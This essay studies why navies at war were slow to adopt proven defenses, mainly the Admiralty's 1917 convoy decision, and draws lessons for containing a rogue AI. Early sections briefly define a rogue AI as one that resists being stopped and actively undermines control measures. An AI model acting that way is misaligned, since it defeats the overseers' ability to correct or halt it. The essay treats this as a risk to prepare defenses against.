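# Why militaries at war were slow to adopt proven defenses, and what this suggests about rogue AI

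## The question and how delay is measured

Armed forces at war have sometimes left a working defense unused for months or years, even when losing could have ended the state they served. In the best-known case, German submarines in the First World War were sinking the merchant ships that Britain depended on for food. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, did not organize ocean-going merchant ships into protected convoys until 1917, though navies had used convoys to guard trade for centuries. The US Navy was also slow to introduce convoys along the American Atlantic coast in 1942. That August, a Japanese squadron surprised Allied cruisers at night off Savo Island in the South Pacific and sank four of them, although the Allied force had radar.

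The people in charge had a motive to act, which is why these old naval failures bear on a newer worry. If an AI system turned on the people running it, and a defense against it existed, would governments and companies use that defense in time? The world wars are one of the few cases where we can check against real losses whether fear is enough to make people adopt a defense in time.

### Convoys, radar and rogue AI

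A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together under naval protection. An escort is a warship or aircraft that protects the convoy, and a merchant ship that crosses alone, without an escort, is sailing independently. Convoys work largely because the sea is so big, even though they put many targets in one place. A submarine's crew can see only a small patch of ocean, and thirty ships in a block are hardly easier to find than one, so most submarines find no ships. A crew that finds the convoy often gets only one chance to fire before the escorts arrive.

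Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and uses the echoes to find the distance and direction of a ship or aircraft in the dark. To benefit from it, a ship needs an operator who reads the echoes correctly and reports them to the captain, and a captain who believes the report. Convoys mostly required navies to rearrange ships they already had, while radar required both new equipment and new habits. A navy could therefore still be late in adopting radar long after the sets were on board.

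A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims against the will of the people responsible for it and resists being stopped. The policy literature more often uses a wider term, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies that term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. Only the active cases fit the definition of a rogue AI. Having aims need not imply an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities such as deception purely by a system's observable behavior, and aims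 can be read the same way.

The narrower definition matters because it is the one that resembles war. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control, such as many automated systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against the people trying to contain it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on a stock exchange, because breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate, from closer monitoring up to shutting down networks or even power supplies. Somebody has to authorize those steps, so the habits of institutions affect the response. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also describes an uncontrolled AI as a new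 kind of threat actor that the usual threats of punishment might not deter.

### The stages of adoption

A proven defense is a protective measure that earlier use or trials had shown to be useful before a force adopted it generally, even if not everyone at the time accepted the proof.

The adoption lag is the time from good evidence that a defense works to its general and competent use. It has three parts. The decision lag is the time it takes for evidence to reach people with the power to act on it and for them to decide. The supply lag is the time it takes industry to build the equipment, or commanders to take it from other work. The training and organization lag is the time it takes crews and staffs to learn the new job, which may mean creating a new office. These lags can overlap, since a navy can train crews on borrowed equipment while factories are still building, so their sum can exceed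 the total adoption lag.

Coverage is the share of the people, ships or systems at risk that a defense protects at a given time. Losses of lives and cargo depend on coverage, because an order to adopt a defense protects nobody until it is carried out. For example, if a defense prevents four in five losses among the ships that have it, but only half the fleet has it and danger is spread evenly, it prevents two in five losses overall.

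The measured length of a delay depends heavily on when the count starts. Suppose one navy cuts its losses to mines with a new kind of sweeping gear. Two years later, another country's navy goes to war and begins losing ships to mines. In month 3 of the war, it tries the gear on a few ships, and the gear works. The trial report sits in a technical branch until month 9, when it reaches the commander-in-chief, who orders the gear for the whole fleet in month 14. Factories have delivered enough sets by month 23, and nearly all the crews can use them properly by month 26.

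| Clock starts at | Delay until the order (month 14) | Delay until general, competent use (month 26) |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign navy's success, 24 months before the war | 38 months | 50 months |
| The navy's own trial, month 3 | 11 months | 23 months |
| The report's arrival on the commander's desk, month 9 | 5 months | 17 months |

By the definition above, the fairest figure for this navy's delay is probably 23 months, made up of 11 for the decision, 9 for supply and 3 for training. A critic could truthfully say that the navy delayed for more than four years, and the commander could truthfully say that the decision took five months. The critic could also justify an earlier starting date by showing that the foreign navy had faced the same kind of mine.

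Delay is just as hard to measure in real cases. Medical researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years on average to reach practice, but the separate estimates that arrived at 17 years measured different parts of the process. The most famous military example is scurvy, a disease caused by lack of vitamin C that killed sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments on twelve sick sailors and found that citrus fruit worked far better than the rest. He published the result in 1753, and the Admiralty ordered a general issue of lemon juice in 1795, 42 years after publication and 48 years after the experiment. The delay would be much longer counting from around 1600, by which time two English captains had recognized the value of lemon juice, according to *Scurvy and the Foundations of the Science of Nutrition*. Hektoen International, a journal of medical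 history, describes a later demonstration, a voyage to the West Indies under Admiral George Rodney that followed the advice of the physician Gilbert Blane and lost nobody to scurvy in the six months to May 1782. The general order came 13 years after that.

Later starting points for measuring the delay deserve more weight than they usually get. Ulrich Tröhler, in a 2003 commentary for the James Lind Library, argues that the Navy's medical board did not act unreasonably for the first thirty years. The board was inundated with proposed cures, and Lind's treatise was one of many. Lind also recommended boiling citrus juice down to a concentrate that would keep at sea, but the heat destroyed much of the vitamin C, so later observers who tried the concentrate could not detect a benefit. Officials were right to doubt the concentrate, and measuring the delay from 1753 judges them by knowledge of vitamins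 that they didn't have.

### Telling inertia from shortage

Institutional inertia is delay caused by an organization's routines, beliefs, incentives or divided authority. Material constraint is delay caused by a real shortage of equipment, trained people or production capacity. The cause of a delay determines what we can learn from it. If a navy was slow because it had no escorts to spare, we can learn something about its shipbuilding capacity but little about how admirals respond to danger.

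Officials' explanations rarely show why a defense was delayed, because they may naturally say "we cannot afford it" whether or not money is the real obstacle. When the Admiralty turned down an earlier proposal to issue lemons, it replied, according to Hektoen International, that the evidence was not persuasive and that lemons were "too expensive". Doubt, cost and bureaucratic reluctance could all have produced that answer. To distinguish between them, a historian has to look at what the organization did with the resources it had.

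Idle resources are the most direct sign of inertia. If suitable warships sit in harbor while unprotected merchant ships are sunk, a shortage of warships cannot fully explain the lack of escorts, although the ships in harbor may be guarding against another real danger. More often, warships are busy with something less useful, such as patrolling empty sea in the hope of meeting a submarine, when commanders could assign them to escort duty instead.

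False figures are harder to classify. Suppose a staff believes that a defense needs 300 ships when a correct count would give 60. The officers sincerely believe they are short of ships, but they are mistaken. That delay belongs under inertia, at least if the mistake was easy to find and nobody looked. A refusal to run a small trial is also hard to blame on scarcity, because a small trial needs few resources, even for a force that is short of everything. By this test, the eighteenth-century Navy did better than its reputation suggests. Lind was able to give malt wort, a sweet infusion that was the favored rival remedy, to 130 scurvy patients under strict supervision. According to the James Lind Library commentary, however, he reported the outcome so cautiously that colleagues could take it as support for the wort, which the Navy went on to issue.

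If the delay instead comes from a real shortage, commanders ask for more equipment and use all of it when it arrives, and coverage rises in step with deliveries. But earlier choices may have caused the shortage. A navy may lack escorts in the second year of a war because it chose to build battleships before the war. Whether to call that inertia or constraint depends on whether we consider the options the navy had before the war or during it.

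Material and organizational causes often delay adoption together. In an analysis of military AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US foreign-policy research institute, notes that mass production of autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components that do not yet exist. Using the drones to full effect would also require new doctrine, force structures and training. Carnegie also notes that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale but still run into institutional inertia. Organizational causes may therefore account for most of the delay in adopting defenses that consist mainly of software and procedures.

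### Two claims about danger

One claim about AI is that institutions act quickly when they face an acute threat, meaning a danger that decision-makers recognize as immediate and potentially fatal to the state or organization. On this view, it doesn't matter much if governments are slow in ordinary times, because leaders who see a mortal threat will override budgets, rules and rivalries. A warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger before it arrives, might be enough to make them act.

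The rival claim is that wartime history shows danger is not enough to make institutions act quickly. The Admiralty was in the middle of a war for national survival and still waited. Carnegie similarly warned about drones that once a major war begins, it might be too late to make the changes. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* proposes preparing dedicated teams and resources beforehand, which also makes most sense if nobody can count on improvising them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, went further and doubted that even powerful and friendly AI systems would manage the defense, partly because people might not trust them. Exercises such as RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants play senior US security officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, offer another kind of evidence, but the participants suffer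 no real losses.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because danger could shrink the decision lag to days while barely reducing the time needed to train people. A historical case tests the first claim only if its leaders recognized the danger, so an admiral who thought submarines were a nuisance is not evidence of how admirals behave when they are afraid.

A worse problem with arguing from famous cases like the convoy delay is that people remember them because the delay did so much damage. When a force adopts a defense promptly, there is no scandal or inquiry, and often nobody writes a book about it. Britain began to convoy merchant ships as soon as war broke out in 1939, so nobody cites that decision as an example of institutional failure. Suppose twenty defenses became available during a war, and the forces adopted sixteen within weeks but took years to adopt the other four.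 A reader of the best-known histories might learn about only those four and conclude that armies and navies never learn.

One clear case of slow adoption is enough to refute the idea that mortal danger always makes militaries adopt defenses quickly. Estimating how often danger fails to do this also requires counting the defenses that militaries adopted quickly and the useless ones they were right to refuse.

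## Why the Admiralty did not convoy merchant ships until 1917

The delay in adopting convoys is a fair test of how leaders act when they are afraid, because the officers responsible knew that Britain was in danger. On October 30, 1916, Admiral John Jellicoe, commander of the Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet, wrote to the prime minister that submarine attacks on merchant ships threatened the Allied cause and would probably increase in the spring. Five weeks later Jellicoe became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy. The attacks did increase in the spring, but he did not approve a general system of convoys until April 27, 1917.

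### Convoys before 1917

As early as 1513 Bishop Fox, the Lord Privy Seal, wrote a letter pleading for "wafters", or escorts, to protect the small ships going to Calais. *Naval Operations*, the official British history of the naval war, quotes the letter (Newbolt, 1931).

An admiral in 1917 could reasonably doubt that convoys in the age of sail proved much about the danger from submarines. A merchant fleet under sail might leave twice a year, and only another ship on the surface could attack it. By 1917 steamers were arriving every day, and a submarine could fire a torpedo while staying out of sight. In *The Crisis of the Naval War*, his own account of that year, Jellicoe (1920) added that sailing ships in convoy could spread out loosely. He thought that steamers facing submarines would have to hold a tight formation, almost like a squadron of battleships, so that a few destroyers could guard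 them.

Troop convoys were a more recent precedent. Telegrams collected by the Naval Staff show that in November 1914 the Admiralty ordered warships to accompany convoys to Malta and Suez. But the threat in those waters came mostly from surface ships. According to Jellicoe, troopships crossed the submarine zone around Britain separately, each with its own escort.

The closest precedent was the trade with Holland. In July 1916, after the Germans had captured two British steamers on that route, destroyers and light cruisers from Harwich, on the east coast, began escorting groups of four to nine merchant ships across at night. Up to February 1917 the route lost one more ship, the *Colchester*, which the Germans captured after it missed its escort on a dark September night. The escort officers were sure that the slowest steamer, the *Orient*, would be torpedoed, but it never was. The route was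 short, and German destroyers were as much of a danger as submarines, so its safety is only weak evidence about the Atlantic. Still, by the autumn of 1916 ordinary merchant crews were crossing the North Sea in groups in the dark, with some straggling.

### The refusals

On November 2, 1916, the War Committee, the ministers who directed the war, asked the admirals about convoys. David Lloyd George, then war secretary, asked Jellicoe whether he had a plan against submarines in the open sea. Jellicoe said he had none, and he disapproved of convoys because they made too big a target. Lloyd George suggested sending a dozen merchant ships with three warships, but Jellicoe answered that merchant ships would never keep close enough together for a few destroyers to protect them. Vice-Admiral Henry Oliver, the chief of the Admiralty's war staff, said it was unwise to escort more than one ship at a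 time in the Mediterranean, since the French had tried it and lost two or three. The Admiralty held its own conference on submarines the next day, and nobody mentioned convoys.

In January 1917 the staff put its view into an official pamphlet, which advised merchant ships to sail singly wherever submarines might attack. The staff argued that a larger convoy was easier for a submarine to hit and harder for its escort to protect. This argument applies only once a submarine has found the convoy, and it leaves out how seldom that would happen. Rear-Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the Admiralty's new Anti-Submarine Division, also objected that ships had different speeds, would straggle at night, and would lose the protection of zigzagging if they sailed in convoy.

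Jellicoe was less certain than his staff. Soon after taking office he warned them that they might have to convoy part of the Atlantic trade to protect it from the *Moewe*, a German surface raider. Oliver replied with a list of difficulties, and Jellicoe wrote on the paper that they should raise the question again later if necessary.

On February 1, 1917, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its submarines sank merchant ships of any nationality without warning. Submarines had been sinking an average of 268,500 tons of shipping a month in the last four months of 1916. Jellicoe gives these figures, in gross tons and without fishing boats, for the months that followed:

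| Ships lost, 1917 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 104,000 | 256,000 | 283,000 | 513,000 |
| Allied | 62,000 | 77,000 | 74,000 | 133,000 |
| Neutral | 116,000 | 131,000 | 149,000 | 185,000 |
| All | 282,000 | 464,000 | 506,000 | 831,000 |

Lloyd George had become prime minister in December. On February 13 he met Jellicoe, Duff and Edward Carson, the First Lord, or political head of the navy, and read them a paper by Maurice Hankey, the War Cabinet's secretary. Hankey proposed using nearly all the small craft that guarded the trade routes to escort convoys instead, perhaps starting with a small experiment. He admitted that he was no expert and that most of the best naval opinion was against him, but he pointed out that the navy always escorted its own battle fleet and troopships.

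The admirals accepted the principles but objected to the practical consequences for the rest of the fleet. Lloyd George did not press them, because he was soon busy with a coming French offensive on the Western Front. The War Cabinet did not properly discuss convoys again for a month. When ministers asked in March, Jellicoe said the Admiralty was considering the matter.

### Testing the objections

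Walter Runciman, then the minister responsible for trade, told the War Committee in November that convoys wasted shipping because every ship had to travel at the speed of the slowest. Convoys did delay ships, but ships sailing alone also lost time, as Hankey noted, by taking roundabout routes and waiting for closed ports to reopen. Those that were sunk could make no more voyages. Suppose that convoys add ten days to a sixty-day round voyage, so that each ship makes about a seventh fewer voyages a year. If sailing alone carries a one-in-ten risk of being sunk on each round voyage, nearly half the ships will be gone after six voyages. The planners later reduced the delay by leaving out ships that could make 12 knots or more and, on most routes, those slower than about 8.5 knots.

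The admirals also feared that twenty ships arriving together would jam the ports. Hankey expected import cuts and mobile battalions of dockworkers to relieve the docks. Ports also had trouble without convoys. The Naval Staff's *Home Waters* (1933), a history written for officers only, lists Liverpool as closed from March 22 to 29, when a German minelaying submarine was working in the Irish Sea. Congestion became a serious problem on one convoy route, though the convoys kept running. In the bad weather of late 1917, ships piled up at Lerwick in the Shetland Islands, where the Scandinavian convoys met, until convoys meant for six or eight ships sometimes had thirty or forty.

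The danger from mines was a reasonable objection to convoys. When ships sailed separately, a minefield usually sank the first to enter it and the others then knew to avoid it, but a convoy could lose several ships almost at once. The staff also expected German submarines to mine the places where convoys gathered, and the submarines did persistently mine the approach to Lerwick. Hankey answered that minesweepers could go ahead of a convoy, which they could not do for hundreds of separate ships, and that convoys could take routes through water too deep for mines. Mines were a reason to choose routes and assembly ports carefully, but torpedoes were doing so much of the damage that sailing alone was not safer overall.

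The objection that merchant ships could not keep station, meaning hold their place in a formation, had the best witnesses, the merchant captains themselves. In February 1917 the naval staff asked a group of captains whose ships were in the London docks whether they could keep station in a convoy of 12 to 20 ships. All of them said no. Their best officers had left for the navy, their engineers were inexperienced and the coal was often poor. Their ships also had no proper means of passing orders for small changes of speed from the bridge to the engine room. The captains thought that two ships could sail together, or possibly three.

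Jellicoe can hardly be blamed for taking the captains' prediction seriously, and he later gave the merchant crews generous credit for proving it wrong. But the captains were predicting how they would perform at something most of them had never tried. The Admiralty could have tested the prediction with a dozen ships, some speaking tubes and a few days of practice, but it did not order a trial until the end of April.

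The remaining obstacle, a shortage of escorts, was real. At the end of February, Jellicoe counted 40 destroyers and sloops (a slower type of escort) available for general convoy and patrol work, and some of these were always under repair or guarding troopships. He estimated that the homeward Atlantic trade alone needed 81 destroyers or sloops and 48 trawlers, which were armed fishing boats suitable only for escorting the slow ships from Gibraltar. The outward Atlantic trade would need another 44 destroyers or sloops. He also wanted about 50 cruisers or armed merchant ships to guard the homeward convoys in mid-ocean, but had 18.

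The Grand Fleet had reason to keep its destroyers, which numbered about a hundred. The German battle fleet could come out at any time it chose with at least 88, while refits and other duties left Jellicoe with only about 70 he could count on. He had already sent eight of the Grand Fleet's destroyers south in February. Sending more would have risked losing a fleet battle, and that defeat might have lost Britain the war in an afternoon.

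Jellicoe had more choice about the 40 ships already protecting trade. He considered using all the fast patrol craft to escort part of the traffic, but decided against it because the other merchant ships would then have no protection and nobody would be there to pick up their crews. This assumes that the patrols were protecting those ships. Hankey thought the patrols on the deep-sea routes were too thin to give much more than nominal protection, and the losses in the table support his view.

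Duff and others also believed that a convoy needed almost as many escorts as merchant ships. As late as April, the admiral at Invergordon in Scotland wanted no more than four or five merchant ships escorted at a time. Anyone who thought convoys needed that many escorts would think the navy had too few, however many it built.

### The miscounted ships

The Admiralty's published weekly statement of ships entering and leaving British ports showed about 2,500 voyages each way. To discourage the Germans, the compilers had counted every call by every coaster and short-distance trader of 300 tons or more, so a small steamer working along the coast could appear several times in a week. Far fewer ships brought food and materials across the oceans.

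Commander Reginald Henderson of the Anti-Submarine Division went to the Ministry of Shipping, which had to know where the merchant ships were, and worked out that the true number of ocean-going ships arriving each week was only 120 to 140. Convoy planners later assumed about 20 merchant ships and six destroyers per convoy. At that rate, 2,500 weekly arrivals would have required 125 convoys and 750 destroyers each week, when Britain had 279 destroyers in home waters. With 140 arrivals, Britain would have needed seven convoys and 42 destroyers.

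This miscount probably explains less of the delay than accounts of the convoy decision often suggest. Jellicoe's estimate of 81 destroyers and sloops would have been many times larger if it had been based on 2,500 ships a week. He dates that estimate to about the end of February, two months before the change of policy. Either he remembered it as earlier than it was, or some of the staff had already excluded coastal traffic. Newbolt claims only that Henderson's revision "no doubt assisted in some degree". But Duff told Lloyd George on April 30 that the number of ships needing convoy had proved more manageable than he had thought, so the false total had misled at least one of the men who influenced the decision.

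This part of the delay was inertia by the test set out earlier for false figures. Another government department in the same city had the correct number, and anyone who knew the shipping business could have seen that the published total was a poor measure of ocean trade.

### The French coal trade

France depended on British coal, and late in 1916 submarines were attacking the coal ships heavily. In February 1917, at the request of the French authorities, the Admiralty started sending the ships across the Channel in groups escorted by armed trawlers. It called these "controlled sailings". By Newbolt's figures, 4,016 ships crossed this way from March to May, and nine were lost. Jellicoe reports 14 losses in 8,825 crossings from March to August, or about one in 630.

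Eleven trawlers covered the longest route, from Mount's Bay in Cornwall to Brest, and fifteen covered the two routes to Cherbourg and Le Havre. Three trawlers might guard twenty coal ships, which contradicted the idea that escorts had to be nearly as numerous as the ships they protected.

The coal ships had advantages that an Atlantic convoy would lack. They were small, had shallow drafts and could make most of the crossing at night, while an ocean convoy would spend at least two days and nights in the danger zone. In March and April, submarines made nearly 200 attacks in the Channel area, but only about 20 were on the coal groups. Darkness can't fully explain this difference, because submarines attacked many single ships at night too.

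By the end of March the Admiralty had six weeks of these results. They were its best evidence for convoys, and they came from a scheme that an ally had requested, run under a name that avoided the word "convoy".

### April 1917

Several things changed within three weeks. On April 3 a conference of officers at Longhope, in Orkney, unanimously recommended convoys for the trade with Scandinavia. Some senior officers along the coast still had doubts, and the admiral at Grimsby preferred to escort valuable ships with single trawlers and protect the rest with destroyer patrols. Duff accepted convoys for the Scandinavian route because its ships had similar speeds and the summer nights were short. Jellicoe ordered a trial, with a report every two weeks.

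The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. Until then, the American government could have obstructed convoys from its ports in order to stay neutral, and the Admiralty could not count on American warships. But the Royal Navy did not need American permission to try a convoy from Gibraltar.

The War Cabinet met on April 23, as reports of the worst losses of the war were coming in. Lloyd George raised convoys again. Jellicoe replied that the subject was still under consideration, that the main obstacle was a shortage of destroyers, and that the Scandinavian trial had not been altogether successful, since two ships in separate convoys had already been sunk. Later that day ministers discussed mines, food reserves and a proposal to build huge unsinkable ships, but the Admiralty did not propose ocean convoys. Two days later the War Cabinet decided that Lloyd George should visit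 the Admiralty and review all its anti-submarine methods.

On April 26 Duff sent Jellicoe an internal note recommending that the Admiralty be ready to introduce "a comprehensive scheme of convoy at any moment". His reasons were the sudden rise in losses, the unexpected safety of the French coal ships, American entry into the war and the danger to the food supply. He attached a paper estimating the trade to be covered and the warships required. Jellicoe approved the recommendation the next day.

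He had just signed the order for convoys, the best available defense, but he did not expect very much from them. He fully recognized how acute the threat was, and on that same April 27 he wrote to Carson that British policy was "heading straight for disaster". His letter mentioned convoys only in passing and proposed instead to withdraw the army from Salonica in Greece, stop bringing in foreign labor and halt every import that the country could live without.

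Lloyd George visited on April 30 and recorded that he was "gratified to learn from Admiral Duff that he had completely altered his view". Duff was still not fond of convoys, but he had calculated that he could now lose three ships out of every convoy without being worse off than before, and he thought this justified an experiment.

### From the order to regular convoys

The first trial convoy left Gibraltar on May 10 with sixteen merchant ships. Two warships disguised as merchant vessels escorted it across the ocean, and three armed yachts helped at the start. Six destroyers from Devonport met it on May 18. The ships kept station well enough, and the main trouble was that some could not reach the speeds their owners claimed. The masters said afterwards that sailing in convoy had greatly relieved the strain of the danger zone. No submarine found the convoy, so the trial answered the objection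 about seamanship but did not show what would happen in an attack.

A second trial left Hampton Roads, Virginia, on May 24 with twelve ships. Two were too slow and dropped out. The other ten zigzagged together, came through fog and heavy weather, and reached Britain safely in June, escorted by eight more destroyers from Devonport. Four further convoys sailed from Hampton Roads that month. In one of the early convoys, a submarine torpedoed the *Wabasha* but could not attack again, and all the other ships in the *Wabasha*'s column escaped. The staff had feared that a submarine inside a convoy would sink ship after ship.

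A committee had meanwhile worked out the full scheme of eight homeward and eight outward convoys every eight days, which required 84 destroyers or similar craft and 52 cruisers or armed escort ships. Jellicoe approved it on June 14, to take effect as the ships became available. Regular sailings began from Hampton Roads on July 2, from Sydney in Nova Scotia on July 10 and from New York on July 14. Outward-bound ships and those from the South Atlantic had to wait. In Jellicoe's account, coverage of the homeward Atlantic trade began at about 40 percent and rose to 60, then 80, then 100 percent.

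The Admiralty took almost six months to decide on convoys, counting from the War Committee's discussion in November 1916, or about four weeks counting from the first solid French coal figures. The navy then needed just over nine weeks to begin regular convoy sailings, and longer to cover all merchant ships. This was strikingly quick, given how many of the objections were about training and equipment.

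American naval officers had the same doubts as the British and kept them longer. In early May the British asked the US Navy Department to send 16 to 20 merchant ships over with a group of destroyers that was already about to leave. The Department answered that armed merchant ships were safer alone and that, if they had to sail together, they should go in groups of four. The merchant ships crossed one at a time, without the destroyers or any other escort.

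The British had also sought American escorts for the mid-ocean part of the New York route. In a May 1 telegram to the British naval representatives in Washington, Oliver (1917) reported that the Admiralty had adopted convoys in principle and asked whether the United States would supply about 14 escorts, but the US Navy balked. The outline plan for the route, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *British Admiralty Memorandum Concerning Convoys from New York and Ports Northward*, also called for 18 destroyers. The British hoped to use the American destroyers arriving at Queenstown in Ireland, and 18 had arrived by May 24.

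By July the Department was no longer refusing, but it wanted to change the system. Among other changes, it proposed that merchant ships gather at a meeting point on the high seas. Vice Admiral William Sims, who commanded the American naval forces in Europe, objected in a cable to Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels on July 3 (Sims, 1917). He explained that nobody could predict a convoy's arrival at a meeting point to within 30 or 40 hours, that ships trying to find each other would have to use their radios too much, and that they would have had no practice in sailing together. He reported that four convoys from Hampton Roads, totaling 350,000 tons, had arrived safely, and he urged full cooperation at least for some time. When he reached London in April, Sims himself had accepted the Admiralty's opinion that convoys were impossible.

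The American doubts weaken any explanation that rests on Jellicoe's cautious temperament or the habits of one British office. Officers in Washington had different leaders and no battle fleet to protect in the North Sea, but they considered convoys and reached much the same conclusion as the Admiralty originally had, even after the British had changed their minds.

### Who changed the Admiralty's mind

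In his own minute of April 30, Lloyd George recorded finding that Duff had already changed his view of convoys. This is the best evidence against the popular story that an obstinate Admiralty would never have adopted them if Lloyd George had not visited and overruled it. Arthur Marder, whose *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* was long the standard history of the wartime navy, also rejected the story that the visit produced the decision, though he criticized the Admiralty for resisting so long. Nicholas Black is more sympathetic to the staff officers in his more recent study, *The British Naval Staff in the First World War*.

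But the dates are also awkward for the Admiralty, because the War Cabinet decided on April 25 that the prime minister would visit, and Duff signed his minute the next day. Henderson's figures and the French coal results cannot have been compiled overnight, so the case for convoys already existed. The prospect of the prime minister going through the files may still have determined when somebody finally asked for a signature. Duff's minute does not mention the visit, but he would hardly have recorded it as his reason for acting.

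Duff's widow gave his side of the story in *The Convoy System* (1945), a letter to The Spectator. She argued that Duff had wanted a comprehensive system and that the War Cabinet had pressed for a partial one. She quoted a letter of May 7, 1917, to Admiral George Bethell at Devonport, in which Duff said he had told them that this "would be folly". She was not a neutral witness, but she was quoting what he wrote at the time, and the National Maritime Museum's catalogue of Duff's *Loose papers relating to the convoy work in 1917-19* also lists his letters to Bethell. The quotation supports her account of what Duff wanted in May, but it doesn't explain why he was among the opponents of convoys in February. The War Cabinet was also not the only reason for a partial system, since Jellicoe did not have enough escorts for a complete one.

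Jellicoe's defense was that convoys started as soon as there were ships to protect them, but Newbolt's figures make that hard to accept. In January the Admiralty thought it could find about 20 destroyers for the outer danger zone and another 20 to 30 old ones for the Channel. In late April it could find 20 to 30 for immediate convoy work, but needed 70 or more. The navy had hardly any more escorts available when it approved convoys than when it was rejecting them. In January Jellicoe believed that protecting one part of the trade at the expense of the rest would be useless or even dangerous, but by the end of April he was willing to begin with one part and add the rest as escorts arrived.

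American entry made that easier, because it gave him ports to sail from and a reason to expect more destroyers. It also helped convoys spread much faster in the summer. The shortage of destroyers therefore explains much of the delay in reaching full coverage, but much less of the delay in starting. British destroyers from Devonport escorted both trial convoys in. Fourteen destroyers were stationed there in early February. They had other work, but borrowing six for a few days would probably have been enough to run the Gibraltar trial three months sooner.

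## What shipping statistics show about convoys and the cost of waiting

The harm done by the Admiralty's delay depends on how much safer merchant ships were in convoy than alone. After the Second World War, two Naval Staff historians, Freddy Barley and David Waters, reviewed the records of the First. For the period of unrestricted submarine warfare, they counted 83,958 escorted sailings in British home waters by ships of more than 500 tons. Submarines sank ships on 257 of those sailings, or about 0.3 percent. Over the same period, they sank 1,500 ships sailing independently.

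The loss counts of 257 and 1,500 don't give the relative risk of sailing in convoy and sailing independently. In the first three months almost every ocean-going merchant ship sailed independently, so independent ships would have made up most of the losses then even if convoys had been useless. Calculating the loss rate for independent ships would also require the number that arrived safely.

### Why the published totals differ

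*Appendix A Convoy System*, the tables at the back of Newbolt's official history, lists 17,082 sailings in 1,147 Atlantic convoys between May 1917 and November 1918, with 167 losses. Of the lost ships, 123 were still in convoy and 44 had straggled or had already parted from the others. *The Submarine War* (1918), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported the Admiralty's announcement at the end of the war, which gave 433 losses among 75,722 convoyed ships. Stephen Roskill, Britain's official naval historian of the Second World War, gave an even lower rate in a 1956 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, but his figure covered only the last three full months of the campaign.

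| What the count covers | Sailings | Losses | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home waters, ships over 500 tons (Barley and Waters) | 83,958 | 257 | 0.31% |
| Atlantic convoys, with stragglers | 17,082 | 167 | 0.98% |
| Atlantic convoys, without stragglers | 17,082 | 123 | 0.72% |
| Admiralty total to October 26, 1918 | 75,722 | 433 | 0.57% |
| Atlantic and home waters, August to October 1918 (Roskill) | 20,000 | 25 | 0.13% |

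Much of the spread comes from the length of the voyages. A night crossing to France and a voyage from New York each count as one sailing, so including short trips lowers the loss rate. For August to October 1918, the official tables list 26 losses in about 3,750 Atlantic sailings, a rate of 0.7 percent. Roskill counts almost the same number of sinkings for those months but divides by 20,000 sailings because he includes home waters.

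Counting ships instead of sailings raises the loss rate, because each ship made several crossings. The official history estimates that the Atlantic convoys lost about 4 percent of the ships that used them. Ministers sometimes counted gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume, instead of ships. In July 1918, the government reported both homeward shipping (30.7 million gross tons) and losses this way, according to Hansard (1918), the record of debates in Parliament. Some published figures are also wrong. The official appendix gives 61 losses in outward convoys, but its monthly tables add up to 51, and the newspaper's "0.51 per cent" should be 0.57.

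Historians also disagree about how to count ships that had left their convoys. Waters (2023), in the republished essay *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, complained that the official statistics of both world wars counted such ships as convoy losses when they were sunk. Early in the second war, Winston Churchill asked the Admiralty to explain the loss of a ship in a convoy bound for Gibraltar. The staff replied that the escort had followed standing orders to turn back at a set latitude, and that the merchant ships had gone on without it. Churchill wrote, "therefore the ship was not in convoy!" By Waters's reckoning, the loss rate of independent ships was seldom less than twice the convoy rate and often ten to twenty times as high.

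Churchill and Waters were right to leave out stragglers if the aim is to measure how well an escort protects the ships beside it. But an official deciding whether to send ships in convoy should count the stragglers, because some ships will always fall behind and nobody knows in advance which ones. For that decision, 0.98 percent is the fairer Atlantic figure.

### Fewer chances of a sighting

Suppose a submarine's lookout can see a single ship 10 miles away. If twenty ships sail in a block two miles across, the outermost ships are only a mile from the center, so the lookout can see the convoy when its center is about 11 miles away. The submarine will sight a lone ship that passes anywhere within a lane 20 miles wide, and a convoy within a lane 22 miles wide. If the twenty ships sail separately, their lanes add up to 400 miles, which gives the submarine about eighteen times as many chances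 of a sighting as the convoy does.

Smoke makes the real advantage smaller. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy analysis of the Second World War, pointed out that a single ship makes smoke only some of the time, while in a large convoy at least one ship is nearly always smoking. In its worked example, the average sighting distance rises from 6 miles for one ship to 11 for eight ships and 23 for sixty-four, roughly in proportion to the cube root of the number of ships. Grouping *n* ships therefore leaves one target instead of *n*, visible about *n*^(1/3) times as far away, so the number of sightings falls by a factor of about *n*^(2/3). Sixty-four ships would be sighted about one-sixteenth as often, and twenty ships about one-seventh as often, which is a smaller reduction than one-eighteenth but still a large one.

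The American analysts estimated that escorts roughly halved a submarine's chance of reaching a firing position once it had found a convoy. But each attack sank about twice as many ships, because a torpedo that missed one ship might hit another. These effects cancel out, and a convoy of thirty ships should lose ships at about a tenth of the rate for ships sailing alone. The actual ratio in American-controlled waters in early 1942 was one-fifth. The analysts suspected that wolf packs explained the gap, because a submarine that sighted a convoy could call others to it by radio. Submarines usually hunted alone in 1917, so the estimate of one-tenth may fit the First World War better.

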